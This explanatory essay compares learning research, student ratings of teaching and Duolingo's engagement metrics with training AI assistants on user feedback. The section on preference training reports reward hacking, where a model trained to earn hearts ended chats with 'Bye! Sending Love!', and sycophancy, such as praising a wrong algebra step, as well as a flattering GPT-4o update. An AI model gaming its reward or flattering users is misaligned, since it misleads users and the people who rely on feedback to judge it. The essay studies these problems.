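# Engagement, satisfaction and learning: what educational software shows about training AI assistants on user feedback

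## Engagement, satisfaction, learning and training on user feedback

Educational software, such as language apps, mathematics homework platforms and reading programs, teaches or drills a subject. AI assistants are chat programs that run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to produce written answers. The companies behind both decide which product changes to keep largely by looking at what users do and what they say they like. Duolingo built its language-learning app this way. Its staff show a change to some users and not to others, compare the two groups, and keep what does well. Makers of AI assistants can also train the model on users' reactions.

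Minutes of use and thumbs-up ratings are proxy measures, which are easy to record and stand in for the outcome that matters. For a learning app, that outcome is what people can do afterwards. For an AI assistant, it is harder to define (it could be a correct answer, a better decision or a new skill), and companies usually train without checking it. In both fields, the question is whether changing a product to raise a proxy measure also improves the outcome. This question became pressing for AI in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Education researchers have studied the question for decades, with the large advantage that they can test what people have learned.

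### Four things to measure in one algebra student

Suppose a fourteen-year-old practices linear equations on an app every evening. Her *engagement* is how much she uses the app, measured in visits, minutes, sessions or consecutive days. Her *satisfaction* is how she rates the app or a lesson in it. Her *assisted performance* is how well she solves equations while the app's hints and worked examples are available. Her *learning* is what she retains after she closes the app.

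The app routinely records the first three, but someone has to measure learning separately. A teacher can test the student before she starts and after she finishes, and the improvement is her learning gain. The second test can be an unassisted test (no app, no hints), a delayed test (say, three weeks after she stops practicing) or a test of transfer, with the equations set in word problems unlike any she has practiced.

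Suppose the company adds a button that shows the next step of any equation. The student stays five minutes longer, gives the app five stars and finishes nineteen problems out of twenty. Three weeks later, working on paper, she might solve eighteen out of twenty, or only eight. The app's records look the same whether the steps taught her the method or the button did the algebra for her. Engagement is still worth measuring, because a student who never opens the app learns nothing from it, and one who hates it will soon stop opening it.

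### Performance during practice and learning afterwards

Psychologists distinguish learning from performance. In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) define learning as changes in knowledge or skill that last through a period without practice and carry over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during practice or right after it. Either can improve without the other. Soderstrom and Bjork review experiments in which people learned a good deal while their scores did not change, and others in which the practice that produced the most errors also produced the most learning.

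Rohrer and Taylor (2007), in *The Shuffling of Mathematics Practice Problems Boosts Learning*, taught college students to find the volumes of several odd solids, such as a wedge and a spheroid. Some students practiced one solid at a time (blocked practice), while others practiced the solids in shuffled order (mixed, or interleaved, practice). The blocked group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed group did far better on a test a week later. This is likely because the blocked group knew which formula to use before reading each problem, so only the mixed group practiced choosing the formula, as the test required.

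Help during practice can mislead in the same way. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1968 experiment with a joystick task in which another person physically guided some of the learners. Those learners did better in training and on tests soon after it. Six weeks later they did worse than learners who had practiced unguided, and no better than people who had only watched. (Steering a joystick is a long way from algebra, so this is a reason to test hints and AI help, and hardly a verdict on them.)

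Samani and Pan (2021), in *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics*, measured practice accuracy, students' sense of how much they had learned, and later test scores in one course. The 350 students were in two lecture sections. For four weeks, one section did homework problems grouped by topic and the other did the same problems in mixed order; then the sections swapped. Each half of the study ended with a surprise test of new and harder problems.

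| | Weeks 1–4, blocked | Weeks 1–4, mixed | Weeks 5–8, blocked | Weeks 5–8, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homework problems solved | 74% | 69% | 76% | 67% |
| Ratings of own learning at "well" or higher | 57% | 51% | 48% | 40% |
| Mean score on surprise test | 43% | 54% | 27% | 47% |

Anyone choosing the homework format by accuracy or student ratings would have picked the blocked version both times, and the students would have learned less. Samani and Pan counted only students who handed in every assignment, a little over 80% of the class, so the results may not hold for students who miss some. The sections swapped formats, however, so a stronger section can't explain why students learned more from mixed practice both times.

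Students in such experiments seem to mistake ease for progress. Bjork and Bjork (2019), in *The Myth that Blocking One's Study or Practice by Topic or Skill Enhances Learning*, describe an experiment in which people studied landscapes by twelve painters and then had to identify who had painted new ones. 78% did better on painters whose work they had studied mixed with others' than on those they had studied one painter at a time, or "blocked". Yet 78% said afterwards that blocked study had helped them at least as much. In a follow-up, researchers first told participants that nine in ten people do better with mixed study, and 60% still said blocked study had helped at least as much. Harder study isn't always better, though, and Bjork and Bjork note that blocked study tends to work better when the hard part is spotting what members of a category have in common.

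### Effect sizes, randomized trials and correlations

A gap of four points between two groups may be a lot on one test and nothing much on another. Researchers therefore divide it by the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely individual scores spread around their average:

effect size = (mean of group 1 − mean of group 2) / SD

Suppose students with a new version of the algebra app average 74 points, students with the old version average 70, and the standard deviation (SD) is 20. The effect size is 4 / 20 = 0.20 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect this size would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

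In *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, Kraft (2020) collected 1,942 effect sizes on standardized tests from 747 randomized trials and found a median of 0.10 SD. He thinks the old rule of thumb that 0.2 SD is small is badly out of line with what school programs achieve, and he proposes calling effects below 0.05 SD small and those of 0.20 SD or more large. In *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most* (2023), he reports that 36% of effects on standardized tests are below 0.05 SD.

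The measured advantage of mixed practice also varies widely between studies. In the experiment with the odd solids, it was 1.34 SD after a week, according to *The role of executive function abilities in interleaved vs. blocked learning*. Doug Rohrer and colleagues then ran a classroom trial with 787 seventh-graders, which the What Works Clearinghouse (2020), a US government reviewer of education research, passed without reservations. There the advantage was 0.83 SD, or 61% against 38% on an unannounced test, as the Institute of Education Sciences (IES), the government's education research agency, reports. Matlen (2026), in *Scaling Interleaved Mathematics Practice*, gives preliminary results from a wider trial of 813 students in eight school districts, who were tested four weeks after practice ended. The advantage was 0.18 SD, just short of statistical significance. That is a respectable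 effect by Kraft's standards, but far smaller than the earlier trials would have led a school to expect. Matlen's test also used problems built like the practice problems, which tends to inflate the result. Kraft notes that effects on tests closely matched to the teaching are often two to four times as large as effects on broad state tests.

All of these are randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. Suppose the algebra company instead looks at its records and finds that students who spend more minutes on the app get better grades. Using the app may have improved their grades, or keen students may use the app more and also do better anyway. Either explanation would produce the same correlation. (Kraft gives the example of taller schoolchildren, who score higher because they are older.) Random assignment spreads keenness and prior skill evenly across the groups, apart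 from chance differences that shrink as the groups grow, so researchers can attribute a later gap between the groups to the app.

Random assignment keeps differences in students' motivation from biasing the result only if researchers compare everyone as assigned, including students who never logged in. This is called an intention-to-treat comparison. Excluding those students would bring the bias back, but including them makes the measured effect smaller. In one tutoring program that Kraft discusses, the effect was 0.23 SD for receiving tutoring and 0.13 SD for being offered it.

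An A/B test is a randomized trial inside a product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta tests new models for the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta randomly assigns users to the current model or the new one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group, and compares the groups' engagement over one week. Such a test can show that the new model caused an increase in engagement, but finding out whether users are better off would require a separate measurement.

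### How an assistant learns from preferences

Preference-based training uses people's judgments to adjust a language model toward answers that people will probably prefer. The algebra student asks an assistant how to solve 3x + 5 = 20, and the model writes two replies. Answer A is the full solution, and Answer B is a question about what she could subtract from both sides. Someone reads both and picks A.

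From many thousands of such choices, engineers fit a reward model: a second model that gives any answer a score, r, as a prediction of how people will judge it. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952, connects scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so the reward model predicts that 73 people in 100 would pick A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, because the formula uses only the difference. During fitting, the penalty for each human choice is −log of the probability that the reward model assigned to that choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B, so an unexpected choice changes the scores more.

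The assistant then writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes the assistant more likely to give high-scoring answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), also at Meta, had their model write four answers at a time and updated it using the highest-scoring one. Other methods use the scores of all the answers.

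Engineers also limit how far the assistant may drift from the earlier model. The reward model learned from particular kinds of answers, and its scores for very different text are little better than guesses. So the training subtracts a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the new model's probabilities for its answers depart from the earlier model's:

training objective = average reward − β × KL(new model, earlier model)

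With β = 0.1, a change that adds 0.5 to the average reward but moves the model 8 units away from the earlier model lowers the overall score, since 0.5 − 0.1 × 8 = −0.3. The earlier model need not stay fixed, and Nie and colleagues instead used a running average of the starting model and later versions.

In this example, the only information from people is which answer they picked. If most people pick the full solution, training will push the assistant toward giving full solutions, whether or not students can then solve the next equation alone. The KL penalty doesn't correct this, because the earlier model wasn't trained on students' test results either.

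### Paid annotators and ordinary users

Feedback on an assistant's answers can come from paid annotators or from the students who use it. Annotators follow written guidelines and must choose between two answers shown side by side. A user who wants help with something normally sees one answer and moves on without rating it. Han and colleagues found that about one in a thousand messages from Meta's assistant drew a heart emoji. Engineers can also train on user signals, which are traces of users' reactions. Nie and colleagues experimented with hearts, thumbs up, thumbs down, written comments, and whether the user sent another message within ten minutes.

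Because there is no second answer to compare, a reward model for a user signal is usually simpler and just estimates the probability that a given answer will get the signal. Han and colleagues trained theirs on a million examples and raised the share with hearts to 10%, because hearts are so rare that the model would otherwise have had very few to learn from.

The two Meta teams lean in different directions on whether to trust users' signals or annotators' judgments. Han and colleagues argue that annotators stand in for people whose goals and values they may not share, and it is true that an annotator doesn't have a student's goal of passing an algebra exam. But they concede that user signals are sparse, crude and sometimes adversarial, and that people rarely reward a refusal even when refusing was right. Nie and colleagues found the signals noisy even after extensive filtering and kept annotators'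 choices as their main reward. A further message is especially hard to interpret, because the student may write again out of curiosity or because the explanation made no sense to her. But using annotators doesn't automatically bring the training closer to users' benefit either. Nie and colleagues' annotators ranked answers by how engaging they were.

Either kind of feedback allows *reward hacking*, which means raising the training score in a way that doesn't serve the score's purpose. Users often leave a heart as they end a chat, and when Han and colleagues trained their model too strongly to earn hearts, it began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. If the student writes that 3(x + 2) equals 3x + 2 and asks whether she has understood, a sycophantic assistant congratulates her. The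 two overlap when agreement earns the approval, but a goodbye line can earn hearts without agreeing with the user. In both cases the company's approval rate would rise, just as it would if the explanations had become clearer.

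## Student ratings of teaching compared with what students learned

Universities have collected approval ratings for much longer than AI companies have. Toward the end of a course, students fill in a form about the professor, and nearly all North American colleges use the average ratings to judge teaching, according to *Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017). Administrators may consult these averages when they hire, promote or set pay. Defenders of the forms argue that students watch the teaching for months and can tell how much they are learning. Critics reply that the forms measure satisfaction, which also depends on grades, whether the course was compulsory and the professor's accent. Researchers can test these claims by comparing the ratings with students' exam results.

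### Active and passive physics classes at Harvard

*Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard. In the twelfth week, the researchers randomly split the students between two rooms, each with an instructor they had never met. One room had an active class on static equilibrium (forces in balance) and the other had a lecture on it. At the next meeting, on fluids, the instructors swapped methods, so every student had one class of each kind.

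Both classes used the same slides, handouts and sample problems. In the lecture, the instructor explained everything as smoothly as possible and solved the problems while students filled in the answers. In the active class, students tried each problem in small groups while the instructor walked around to help, and then saw the same solution. Both classes differed from the regular course, which mixed lecturing with occasional questions and quizzes.

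Students ended each class by rating statements such as "I feel like I learned a great deal from this class." They then took a twelve-question multiple-choice test. The instructors hadn't seen the test, and its author hadn't seen their slides.

Students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after the active classes than after the lectures, but rated their own learning 0.56 SD lower. That difference in scores would put the average student from the active class ahead of about two-thirds of those in the lecture. Students also rated the lectures as better teaching and more strongly wanted all their physics classes taught that way. The pattern was the same for both topics.

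Students took the test minutes after the class, so it measured what they could do that day, and the gap in scores might have grown or shrunk by the final exam. Still, the students were rating the same class that the test covered, and on average they gave higher ratings to the type of class that led to lower scores.

### Why the lecture felt better

Deslauriers and colleagues think the main reason is fluency, meaning how easy the material feels to take in. A polished lecture is easy to follow, and students take that ease as a sign that they are learning. When they get stuck on a problem, they notice how little they understand and assume the effort means they are failing.

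In interviews with 17 of the students, 15 called the active classes disjointed compared with the lecture. Fourteen mentioned frustration or confusion, and ten worried that nobody would correct their mistakes. None complained about working in groups. Across the whole sample, students who rated the instructor as effective also felt that they had learned more, by 0.51 SD, and once the researchers took this into account, the type of class no longer affected how much students felt they had learned. This evidence is limited because both measures are ratings, and a student who enjoyed the class might give high marks for both. Deslauriers and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory experiment that provides more direct evidence. People watched a five-minute video of either a fluent lecturer or one who spoke unclearly and avoided eye contact. Those who saw the poor speaker expected to remember less but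 remembered just as much.

Inexperienced students may also misjudge their learning because they don't know enough physics to notice the gaps in their understanding. Students who started the course with a better grasp of mechanics judged their learning somewhat more accurately.

Instructors might be able to fix this by telling students about it. In another physics course taught with active classes, the instructor gave a 20-minute talk near the start of the semester on fluency and the results of the experiment. By the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they had come to think better of active learning, and 75% said the talk had helped. That is more encouraging than the painter experiment, in which most people kept their mistaken view even after a warning. But there was no comparison group without the talk, and students might have come to like the method anyway. The survey also measured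 students' opinion of active learning, so it doesn't show whether they became better at judging how much they had learned in a given class.

Other results are mixed. *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction* (2021) found a correlation consistent with the Harvard experiment. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, against 77% in classes with little. But in *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, a randomized trial in which students again had both kinds of class, they felt they had learned more in the active one. The researchers suggest that medical students, who already have a degree and a year of medical school behind them, may be better at judging their own learning. Allen and Baughman (2016), in *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is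 Associated with Higher Knowledge*, compared two versions of a statistics workshop. Students in the active version finished with more knowledge and confidence but were no more satisfied, though with only 39 students a modest difference would have been easy to miss. So effort doesn't always lower ratings, and whether it does may depend on how experienced the students are and how well the instructor runs the class.

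### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

To find out whether highly rated professors prepare students well for later courses, researchers have to follow students beyond a single class. Ordinary university records can't settle the question, because students choose their professors and weak students drop the subject. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by using data on 10,534 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its core courses, and everyone who takes introductory calculus must go on to further mathematics, physics and engineering, even humanities majors.

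Grades there are also unusually comparable. All calculus sections have the same syllabus and exams, and one professor marks question 1 for every student, another marks question 2, and so on. A generous professor therefore can't do much to raise his or her own students' grades.

Carrell and West estimated how much better or worse than expected each calculus professor's students did in calculus and in the follow-on courses. They compared both estimates with the professor's student ratings. Professors with higher ratings tended to have students who did better in calculus (a rank correlation of 0.36) and worse in the follow-on courses (−0.31). Students' answers about how much they had learned followed the same pattern. The professor whose students did worst in the follow-on courses ranked sixth in student ratings.

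These correlations reflect how the professors ranked, but their effects on scores didn't differ much. A professor one standard deviation better than average raised scores by only about 0.05 SD, whether in calculus or in later courses. I estimate from these figures that an extra point on the question about how much students had learned went with scores about 0.02 SD lower in follow-on courses, which is tiny by Kraft's standards.

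The negative result is also less certain than the positive one. Carrell and West compared six rating questions with grades in follow-on courses. All six relationships were negative, but only three were statistically significant at the usual 5% level. In an earlier version of the paper, they described ratings as just "poor predictors" of later achievement across all the subjects they studied.

Carrell and West can only speculate about the cause. Professors saw the exam in advance, and the less experienced ones may have taught closely to it while others spent time on deeper understanding. This would fit the finding that students of professors with more than three years' experience scored lower in calculus but higher later. But students who got a disappointing calculus grade may also have worked harder the next year, in which case the professor deserves no credit for the improvement.

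### Studies of courses with many sections

Most of the evidence comes from large courses in which different instructors teach separate sections and all students take the same exam. Researchers check whether the sections with higher average ratings also have higher average scores. In 1981, Peter Cohen combined 68 such comparisons and found a correlation of 0.43 between instructor ratings and student achievement. He concluded that students do "a pretty good job" of telling which teachers they learn from, and later authors cited him hundreds of times. In 1989, Kenneth Feldman found a correlation of 0.57 between achievement and ratings of how well teachers prepared and organized their courses.

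Uttl and colleagues argue that these figures are too high because many of the studies were very small, some covering only five sections. A correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be statistically significant with five sections, but only 0.28 with fifty. If journals prefer significant results, the small studies they publish will be mostly those that found very large correlations by chance. Cohen and Feldman also gave a study of five sections as much weight as one of fifty. When Uttl and colleagues reanalyzed the same data with a correction for small studies, Cohen's correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.27 and Feldman's from 0.57 to 0.05.

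They then collected 97 studies of their own. The average correlation was 0.23, or 0.12 after the correction. In the 34 studies that accounted for students' prior knowledge or ability, it was 0.16 before the correction and −0.06 after, neither clearly different from zero. These 34 studies are more informative because able students may get better grades and give kinder ratings whatever the teaching is like.

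Statistical choices partly determine how close the estimate is to zero. Without two small studies that had extreme negative results, the average correlation across the remaining 32 rises to 0.20, which is clearly above zero before the correction but not after it. The largest studies need the least correction, but their results vary widely: the top five, with 75 to 190 sections each, found correlations of 0.29, 0.21, −0.09, −0.26 and 0.04. I read this as good evidence against Cohen's figure and weaker evidence that the true relationship is exactly zero everywhere. Nearly all of these studies also stop at the end of the course, so they couldn't have detected the later effects that Carrell and West looked for.

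### Ratings of workplace training

Companies that train their staff have the same problem. Many of them use a scheme that Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959, which sorts evaluations into four levels:

1. *Reactions:* what trainees thought of the course.
2. *Learning:* what they know or can do at the end of it.
3. *Behavior:* whether they work differently afterwards.
4. *Results:* whether the organization benefits, for example through higher sales or fewer accidents.

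*A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998) cites a survey in which companies collected trainees' reactions for over 90% of their courses, tested learning in about a third, and checked behavior in about a tenth. Reactions are the easiest of the three to collect, so it would be useful if they predicted learning and behavior.

On the whole they don't. Alliger and colleagues combined 34 studies and found a correlation of 0.08 between reactions and tests taken right after training. For how much trainees *liked* the course it was 0.02, and for how *useful* they thought it was, 0.26. Judgments of usefulness also had a correlation of 0.18 with later performance on the job, while knowledge tests at the end of training managed only 0.11. Trainees know whether their boss and their equipment will let them use a new skill, and a test can't measure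 that. (The figure of 0.18 comes from just three correlations, so the ranking could easily change.)

A later meta-analysis, *A review and meta-analysis of the nomological network of trainee reactions* (Sitzmann, Brown and colleagues, 2008), found that ratings of usefulness and enjoyment predicted learning equally well, so companies would not get a better measure of learning by asking about usefulness instead. QIC-WD's *Trainee Reactions*, a 2022 research summary from a US center on workforce development, describes the overall link between reactions and learning as modest for knowledge right after training and absent for knowledge tested later. Usefulness ratings keep a modest link with performance on the job. Sitzmann and colleagues also found that reactions tracked outcomes more closely in courses that made heavy use of technology, which is mildly encouraging for educational software.

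### What ratings are good for

Trainees' reactions do measure some things well. In Sitzmann and colleagues' analysis, they were closely related to the trainer's style (a correlation of 0.66) and to how much human contact the course involved (0.56). They also predicted how much trainees' motivation rose during the course and, less strongly, their confidence. When people study alone, their comments can reveal faults that nobody else would notice, such as a confusing exercise. Asking people is also the obvious way to find out whether they are satisfied.

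Trouble starts when someone uses ratings to choose between teachers, and then it matters a great deal whether the correlation with learning is weak or negative. Suppose a dean picks the higher-rated of two instructors. If ratings and effects on students both follow bell curves, the correlation r gives the chance that this instructor is also the one whose students do better:

chance = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

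| Outcome compared with ratings | Correlation | Chance of picking the better instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Course exam, Cohen's 1981 estimate | 0.43 | 64% |
| Course exam, all 97 studies, corrected | 0.12 | 54% |
| Course exam, 34 studies that allowed for prior ability, corrected | −0.06 | 48% |
| Air Force Academy, calculus grades | 0.36 | 62% |
| Air Force Academy, follow-on grades | −0.31 | 40% |

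If the correlation between ratings and learning is near zero, choosing the higher-rated instructor is, on average, no better or worse for students than choosing at random. If the correlation is −0.31, the dean would do better to pick the lower-rated instructor, and a college that kept promoting by ratings would slowly make its teaching worse.

An average near zero can also include some changes that move ratings and learning in the same direction and others that move them in opposite directions. Correcting a muddled handout probably raises both, but in the Harvard lectures, solving every problem for the students raised ratings and lowered test scores. We also can't predict from correlations among existing teachers what will happen once people set out to raise their ratings. Carrell and West point out that a professor can do so by inflating grades or cutting content. An AI assistant might similarly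 raise its ratings by flattering its users.

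## Duolingo and its changing measures of learning time

Duolingo, like the dean choosing between instructors, has to make decisions before it knows how much anyone has learned. Its staff test hundreds of changes to the app every week, but a proper study of whether people can read or speak more Spanish takes months. They therefore need a proxy measure that the app can record within days. The company has replaced its measure several times and published its reasons.

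The choice affects many people. Duolingo's *shareholder letter Q2 2026* (2026) reports that 58.7 million people used the app on an average day in the second quarter of 2026, and 140.6 million in an average month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) puts the daily figure for the third quarter at 64.9 million, 29% more than a year earlier. These are the company's own counts, and no outside party has validated them. In its *Form 8-K/A* (2026), filed with the US financial regulator in February, Duolingo set a goal of 100 million daily users in 2028 and said it would put "teaching better and user growth" ahead of short-term revenue.

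### From counting sessions to weighting minutes

In an undated post on its blog, Duolingo explains that it began by counting *total sessions*, on the idea that people who do more learn more. Every completed activity counted as one session, whether it was a lesson, a short story or a round of a timed matching game. But harder lessons take longer, so someone with fifteen minutes might finish five easy sessions or only three hard ones. Repeating short, easy material therefore raised the count, and a change that moved learners to harder lessons could lower it and look like a failure.

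The company then switched to *time spent learning*, which removed the penalty for long lessons. But a small group of very studious users accounted for much of the total. When staff changed a competitive feature, such as the leaderboards that rank users by points, most of the extra minutes came from people who were already doing more than enough. So the company set a standard of fifteen minutes a day and tried to raise the share of learners who reached it.

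Staff next looked at how people spent their fifteen minutes and decided that some activities taught more than others. Duolingo introduces new words and grammar on the *path*, the main sequence of lessons through a course. Other activities, such as timed challenges and extra practice, don't move the learner along it. The current measure, *Time Spent Learning Well*, therefore counts them at half value:

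Time Spent Learning Well = minutes on the path + 0.5 × minutes in other lessons

Suppose Ana and Ben each have fifteen minutes. Ana plays five three-minute matching games, and Ben completes three five-minute lessons on the path.

| Measure | Ana: five matching games | Ben: three path lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Total sessions | 5 | 3 |
| Time spent learning | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time Spent Learning Well | 7.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

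Ana scores higher on sessions, the two tie on time, and Ben scores higher on the current measure. If Ben is learning more Spanish, each replacement was an improvement. But Ana can catch up by playing for half an hour. And if Duolingo improves its explanations so that Ben finishes the same three lessons in twelve minutes, his score drops to 12 unless he starts another lesson. The formula also doesn't measure whether either of them remembers anything the next day. Duolingo calls the formula rough and doesn't explain why other lessons count for half.

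### Learners who chased points

The app's rewards led to some of the behavior that distorted these measures. Users earn experience points (XP) for completing activities. Each week the app puts them in groups of thirty, ranks them by points, and moves people up or down between leagues.

*When Gamification Spoils Your Learning* (Hadi Mogavi, Haq and colleagues, 2022) studied people who became absorbed in earning points and neglected the language. The researchers analyzed 30,618 comments from nine years of Duolingo's forums and interviewed 15 users who admitted to misusing the game features. Some had repeated the easiest skill or the same story over and over because it earned points quickly. Others had cheated outright. One interviewee described "seeing real learning as an obstacle to my success in gamification" after many nights of collecting points.

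The leagues could make this behavior seem reasonable. The app described a goal of 50 points a day, or 350 a week, as "extreme", yet one user complained of dropping out of the top league after a week with 800. Another interviewee had a tenth as many points as everyone else on the leaderboard, assumed they were all cheating, and so started cheating too.

We can't tell from this study how common point-chasing is. Hadi Mogavi and colleagues searched the forums for words such as "cheat" and "misuse", and even then complaints about misuse were a minority, at around 21%. They also chose interviewees who had misused the app, and they didn't test anyone's language skills. But Duolingo describes the same problem. It says users could complete a monthly challenge by earning points in bulk in the last few days of the month, so it based the challenges on varied tasks instead.

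Duolingo also raised the points for lessons on the path, so that people would have to study new material to climb the leaderboard. In an experiment, a partial version of this change added about 1.1 million minutes a day and the full version about 1.8 million. Spread across today's users, the larger figure would be only about two seconds a day each, though people who compete hard may have changed their habits a great deal. The experiment suggests that Duolingo can steer people with points, and can steer them further with a stronger incentive. The result is in minutes, so we don't know how much more anyone learned.

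The same is true of two other results. Staff tried shorter lessons, hoping that people would do more of them, but Time Spent Learning Well fell. Adding new material to the path always raised it. Duolingo suspects that learners enjoy making progress and seeing new content. That seems plausible, but a longer course also gives people more to spend time on, however well it teaches them.

### The argument for putting retention first

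Duolingo accepts that some of what people do in the app teaches them little. Its philosophy is "they can't learn if they churn", where churning means quitting the app. On a bad day, a quick challenge that keeps a daily streak going is better than nothing, because the learner is more likely to come back the next day.

People do give up on Duolingo. *The effectiveness of app-based and classroom-based instruction on L2 learning and motivation* (González-Fernández and de la Viña, 2025) cites a study of university students who had Duolingo to supplement their classes and logged in fewer than ten times in a year. It also describes a 2019 study by James and Mayer, in which college students studied Italian at home for seven sessions, with either Duolingo or an online slideshow. Both groups learned about the same amount, but the Duolingo users enjoyed it more and were more willing to continue. If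 that willingness lasts, the Duolingo users will eventually learn more, even though they learned no more in each session.

The company's main measure of retention is the share of a day's users who return the next day, counting only those who had also been active at another time in the previous week. In the second quarter of 2026 this was 84%, a record and about a percentage point higher than a year earlier. Luis von Ahn, the chief executive, told investors that even "tiny changes" in this rate have large effects over time, as Customer Experience Dive (2026) reports. A simple model shows why. If each user returns the next day with probability r, and never comes back after missing a day, the average user stays for

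1 / (1 − r) days

That is 5.9 days when r is 83% and 6.25 days when r is 84%. With the same number of people joining each day, the extra percentage point eventually produces about 6% more daily users. (Real users often miss a day and return, so this only gives a sense of the scale.)

Retention is one of three things that determine how much a person learns:

total learning = days of use × minutes per day × learning per minute

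A change that keeps people for 10% more days but lowers learning per minute by 15% leaves them worse off, since 1.10 × 0.85 = 0.935. Duolingo's usage records would show only the gain in days. The argument is therefore a good reason not to neglect retention, but it doesn't justify every feature that brings people back. In June 2026, for example, the company let people restore their longest-ever streak by completing three lessons. About 15.4 million did so, nearly 8 million of whom had no active streak at the time. For anyone who had given up, three lessons are better than none, but any further benefit depends on whether they carry on and what they study.

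Streaks can also drive people away. Hadi Mogavi and colleagues quote a forum user who said their brother had abandoned his account after losing a 110-day streak.

### Tests built into the app

Duolingo has also tested learning directly. *Methods for Language Learning Assessment at Scale* (Portnoff, Gustafson and colleagues, 2021), written entirely by Duolingo employees, describes two tests that the company built into its courses. At the time, a course consisted of units, each containing 25 to 30 skills on themes such as travel or animals. Learners had to complete the basic level of every skill, and could then move on or repeat the same material at up to four harder levels. Portnoff and colleagues wanted to know whether the optional levels helped.

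The *Checkpoint Quiz* came at the end of each unit and had fifteen questions. Seven covered the unit the learner had just finished, seven covered the next unit, and the last was a writing task. The seven questions about the next unit came up again at the following checkpoint, so staff could compare learners' answers from before and after they studied the unit. The company kept these questions out of the lessons and gave no feedback on the answers, so learners couldn't do well just by memorizing sentences they had practiced.

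*Review Exercises* were a quicker but cruder measure than the quizzes. The app took one exercise from three or five skills earlier and inserted it at a random point in a randomly chosen lesson. This worked in every course and produced roughly ten times as much data. But the exercises came from ordinary lessons, and nobody had checked how well they measured learning.

In four months of quiz data, learners who had completed more optional levels were more likely to correct their earlier mistakes. An extra level was associated with more improvement than an extra story or practice session. But Portnoff and colleagues point out that these results may only reflect which learners choose to do optional work.

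They tried to get around this with *regression discontinuity*, a method that compares people just on either side of a cut-off. For example, a Review Exercise might come from the fourth lesson on animals. Some learners have repeated lessons one to four at the next level, while others have repeated only one to three. Both groups chose to do optional work, and they differ by a single lesson. Those who had repeated the relevant lesson were more likely to get the exercise right. This was clear for the first optional level, and the results for higher levels pointed in the same direction but were less certain.

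Portnoff and colleagues interpret this as cause and effect, which is a bit strong. Studies of this kind typically use a rule, such as a pass mark, to place people on either side of a cut-off. Here the learners decided where to stop, and someone who quits just before the fourth lesson may differ from someone who carries on. The test also closely matched the practice, because one group had seen the lesson containing the exercise an extra time. The result is good evidence that repeating a lesson helps people remember that lesson, but little evidence of whether they could hold a conversation.

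After this analysis, the company added prompts encouraging people to try the higher levels. In A/B tests, the prompts increased the number of optional lessons completed by more than 10%, and people studied more overall. Duolingo had used a measure of learning to decide what to encourage, but the results it published for the prompts are again about activity. In 2022 it went further and put everyone on a single path through the difficulty levels. In a summary of its research, Duolingo says learners on the path scored higher in reading and listening than those who had used the old layout, but it doesn't say whether it assigned people to the layouts at random.

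### How much learners gained

*The effects of frequency, duration, and intensity on L2 learning through Duolingo* (Sudina and Plonsky, 2023) provides the most detailed evidence on whether time in the app predicts learning. The researchers tested near-beginners in Spanish and French, let them use Duolingo as they liked for six months, and tested them again. Of the 787 people who took the first test, 287 were in the final sample. Participants had to log in at least twice a week to qualify, so the results describe people who kept using the app. Duolingo funded the study through a grant and supplied the usage data.

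Learners improved by 0.29 SD on an oral test, in which they repeated sentences they had heard, and by 0.36 SD on a written test, in which they filled in missing parts of words. There was no comparison group, so these figures can't be measured against Kraft's benchmarks, and some of the improvement may come from having taken the test before. But few participants were taking classes or using other apps, so Duolingo is the most likely source of most of the improvement.

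Participants averaged about 17 minutes a day. The table gives the correlations between different kinds of use and improvement on each test.

| Use over six months | Oral gains | Written gains |
|---|---|---|
| Total minutes | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Lessons completed | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Reviews at the end of a level | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| Logins | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Stories completed | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| Extra practice of finished skills | −0.06 | 0.08 |

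Minutes were modestly related to written gains and practically unrelated to oral gains. The number of lessons completed predicted both somewhat better. When Sudina and Plonsky included minutes and lessons in the same model of written gains, only lessons still predicted them. This might be because slower learners need more minutes to finish the same lesson.

None of these measures predicts gains well, and the models that combined the best of them explained only about 4–6% of the variation in gains. The true relationships could be stronger. Some participants found the tests too hard, which would hide part of their progress, and most people logged in nearly every day, which makes it hard to see the effect of logging in more often. A standard correction for this lack of variation raises the correlation between logins and oral gains from 0.14 to 0.46. That would support Duolingo's emphasis on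 getting people to return, but the corrected figure is an estimate for a more varied group that nobody tested. A few extreme users may also have affected the results. One participant completed 13,346 stories, about 73 a day, which looks a lot like point-chasing.

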